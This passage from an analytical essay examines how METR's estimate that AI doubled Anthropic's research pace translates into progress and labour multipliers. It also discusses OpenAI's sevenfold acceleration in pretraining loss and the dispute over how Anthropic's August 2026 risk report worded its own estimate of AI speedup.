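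If that is right, Anthropic's before-and-after ratio could have been 2x while its progress multiplier was close to 1x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this explanation remains possible because a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

METR partly agrees about the timing. It thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration that remained a year later, perhaps about 80%. Its reasons are redacted. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that appears in the published text only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

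METR also reports that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The multiplier could still be large, but so far the case for 80% depends on AI's help to human researchers, which is hard to measure.

### Why "80% due to AI" does not fix a multiplier

Call the old pace 1 and the present pace 2. The company has gained 1, and 80% of that is 0.8. There are at least three ways to turn this into a figure for AI's effect:

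- Subtract AI's share from the present pace. Without AI, the pace would be 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67x.
- Add AI's share to the old pace. This gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8x.
- Give AI 80% of the logarithm of the speedup. This gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74x.

On this reading of the 80%, the progress multiplier is 1.67x, because the multiplier is the company's present pace divided by what its pace would be now without AI. The 1.8x figure compares AI's contribution with the old pace and leaves out everything else that has changed since.

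AI's percentage share of the gain is ambiguous because causes of faster progress often multiply. Suppose other changes made Anthropic 1.2x as fast and AI made it 1.67x as fast, for a total of 2x. Removing AI would lower the pace from 2x to 1.2x, a drop equal to 80% of the gain. But adding AI without the other changes would raise the pace from 1x to 1.67x, which is only 67% of the gain. Measured with logarithms, AI's share is 74%.

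The choice of method matters more at higher speeds:

| Present pace, compared with the old one | AI's share subtracted | Logarithmic split | AI's share added to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (METR would not be surprised) | 1.23x | 1.23x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models included) | 1.30x | 1.31x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (main estimate from AECI) | 1.61x | 1.67x | 1.72x |
| 2x (METR's judgement) | 1.67x | 1.74x | 1.80x |
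| 3x (METR would not be surprised) | 2.14x | 2.41x | 2.60x |

For a present pace near 2x, uncertainty about the pace matters much more than the choice of method. AI's 80% share is also uncertain. If it were 60%, still a majority, subtracting it from a 2x pace would give a multiplier of 1.43x.

AI's share of the speedup could also exceed 100%. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, but harder problems would have slowed it to 0.8 without AI, then AI added 1.2, or 120% of the increase, and the multiplier is 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5x. A share of 80% implies that Anthropic would have sped up somewhat even without AI, so it is worth checking whether METR allowed for ideas getting harder to find.

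*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, combines METR's 2x and 80% and concludes that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x relative to historical levels. Subtracting AI's share gives 1.67x and the logarithmic split gives 1.74x, both of which round to 1.7x. Simple addition gives 1.8x, or about 1.7x if one starts from the measured 1.9x instead of 2x.

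This was far above what they had expected. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised.

Lifland and colleagues also warn that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7x as productive. If algorithms would supply half to two thirds of progress without AI, an overall multiplier of 1.7x requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.1x to 2.4x as fast, and the company's researchers must have sped up by more than that.

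### From overall progress back to researchers

Cotra used METR's result to work out how much more, by reversing the usual conversion from faster researchers to faster progress:

1. AI roughly doubles overall progress.
2. Training compute supplies part of that progress and has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must be about 2.5x to 3x as fast. Cotra widens this to 2x to 3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
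3. Labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or 4x to 9x.
4. Because of diminishing returns, the speedup in labour must be higher still after several months, perhaps 10x.

The second step depends on the share of progress that algorithms would supply without AI:

speedup of algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall multiplier − 1) ÷ algorithms' share

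With an overall multiplier of 2, a share of two thirds gives 2.5x and a share of one half gives 3x, the two ends of Cotra's range. The table keeps those two shares, changes one other assumption at a time, and leaves out the fourth step.

| Assumption | Algorithmic progress | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress, labour exponent 0.5 | 2.5–3x | 6.3–9x |
| AI's overall multiplier is 1.67x | 2–2.3x | 4–5.4x |
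| AI's overall multiplier is 1.3x | 1.5–1.6x | 2.1–2.6x |
| AI's overall multiplier is 3x | 4–5x | 16–25x |
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 2.5–3x | 3.7–4.8x |
| Labour exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt's) | 2.5–3x | 5.3–7.4x |
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 2.5–3x | 21–39x |

Working backwards from overall progress to labour magnifies every error. Even if the exponent is exactly right, a range of 1.3x to 3x in overall progress becomes a range of about 2x to 25x in labour. Cotra's range for labour has a lower bound of 4x, which corresponds to the 1.67x multiplier on overall progress, so that range allows for AI having caused only 80% of the acceleration. It doesn't cover all of METR's uncertainty about the pace, or the full range of exponents that Greenblatt finds plausible.

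The third step also assumes that scarce chips do not limit what faster labour can achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration is evidence against a low limit, because progress roughly doubled when growth in labour sped up but growth in compute did not. He writes that this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though chips could still become a bottleneck later.

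These arguments risk being circular. Davidson's assumes that AI greatly increased research labour, and Cotra's assumes that compute is only a mild bottleneck, but METR's 2x figure cannot establish both. Davidson recognises a version of this problem. He thinks some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. The more one doubts that AI caused the acceleration, the more one has to conclude that the same research effort now brings more progress than before.

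The fourth step can use the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year. Keeping algorithmic progress at twice its old pace then requires 4x labour at first, 10x after about five months and 36x after a year. Keeping it at 2.5x requires 6.3x labour at first and about 25x after five months.

Cotra's 10x therefore fits a doubling of algorithmic progress that has lasted about five months. That duration seems plausible if AI's contribution was still small in late 2025, as METR believes. The 10x would be too low if AI had sustained the doubling for a full year, unless ideas get harder to find more slowly than the calibration assumes. Because the 10x is so sensitive to these inputs, its closeness to the staff's informal 12x is weak confirmation.

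### Why a ratio of slopes depends on the scale

Cotra's first step also assumes that when AECI rises twice as fast, effective compute grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. This holds only if each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index.

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows 10x in one year and 100x in the next. Suppose also that each tenfold increase doubles the length of the tasks its models can do and lowers their prediction error by about 11%.

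| Measure | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year's change ÷ first year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 110x |
| Effective compute, in factors of ten | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2x |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6x |
| Prediction error | 1 | 0.891 | 0.708 | 1.7x |

Every row describes the same two years. Converting a scale's units, such as from hours to minutes, doesn't change the last column because it multiplies both years' changes by the same amount, but taking logarithms does change it because that stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

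Measuring progress in time avoids this dependence on scale. At the old rate of 10x a year, the second year's improvement would have taken two years, so the developer is moving 2x as fast whichever scale describes the models. AI 2027's definition has this advantage because it counts weeks. But one still has to know what the developer would have achieved in those weeks without AI. If an analyst estimates this by extending the old trend as a straight line, the answer again depends on the scale, because a line that is straight on one scale may be curved on another.

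Some measures suggest much slower growth than AECI does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with internal figures on real work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more relevant here because a constant gap would not affect the growth rate. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from ECI scores predict. METR's 2x, which concerns well-specified tasks, may therefore overstate the acceleration on messier work.

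### OpenAI's sevenfold figure

OpenAI's data use a different scale, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1x as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give between 4x and 10x, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

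The sevenfold figure is a before-and-after ratio for one stage of training. It includes everything that improved the models at that stage, such as larger training runs, better data and algorithms, more staff and help from AI. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later and had supplied much of OpenAI's earlier progress. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

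The ratio is also large because the earlier rate was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can make almost any recovery look large. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that a backlog could explain most of the change. The commenter's account is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The company could then also use computing power that it had not been able to put into pretraining before.

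A backlog can produce a large ratio even if research does not speed up. Suppose a developer finds improvements at a steady pace but cannot use them for two years. If it then adds the whole backlog to its models within six months, along with the improvements found in those months, the models gain two and a half years of improvements in half a year. That is five times the pace of the research, and the ratio is even higher when compared with the flat period before. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. That seems a reasonable starting point, although AI may also have helped to clear the backlog.

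There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

OpenAI's 7x and Anthropic's 2x do not show that OpenAI accelerated more. OpenAI's figure measures improvement in how well partly trained models predict code, relative to a nearly flat period. Anthropic's measures improvement in how well finished models do on tests, relative to a period when results were already improving steadily. Neither figure is a progress multiplier, and METR's guess of 80% applies only to Anthropic.

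Measures of finished models show no matching break for OpenAI. In a research note of December 5, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and improving this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and on this skill to different degrees over time. The note is preliminary, but if the explanation is right, progress on loss and on test scores can accelerate at different times at the same company.

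Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years before. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and argues that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the company's models but hardly changed their loss. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

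### The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below 2 in that version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

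METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's sentence fairly described its central estimate, and the company thought that estimate was probably too high, which is a reason to put the true figure below 2x. But readers of the public report could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2x or 1.97x. The difference between 1.97x and 2x is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Even METR's later interval, which was based on more recent models, ran from 1.5x to 2.8x. METR has the better case on this point, because readers would have learned from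 the private wording that the company might already be above 2x.

METR had raised a related problem in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

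Anthropic moved closer to METR's position in its November securities filing, where it acknowledged that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's view that Anthropic had already met the threshold is harder to defend under the July rules, which compare Anthropic's pace with both its past pace and the pace it would have had without AI. If Anthropic was moving at twice its past pace, and would have moved at 1.2 times its past pace without AI, it met the first test but reached only 1.67x on the second. It would pass both if its pace without AI had stayed at its past level or fallen.

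Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings when the Associated Press asked. The loss curve Anthropic published a month later does not settle the dispute, because it leaves out reinforcement learning and cannot separate AI's contribution from other causes. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be more useful. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and suggests that lawmakers should want to see METR's full report.
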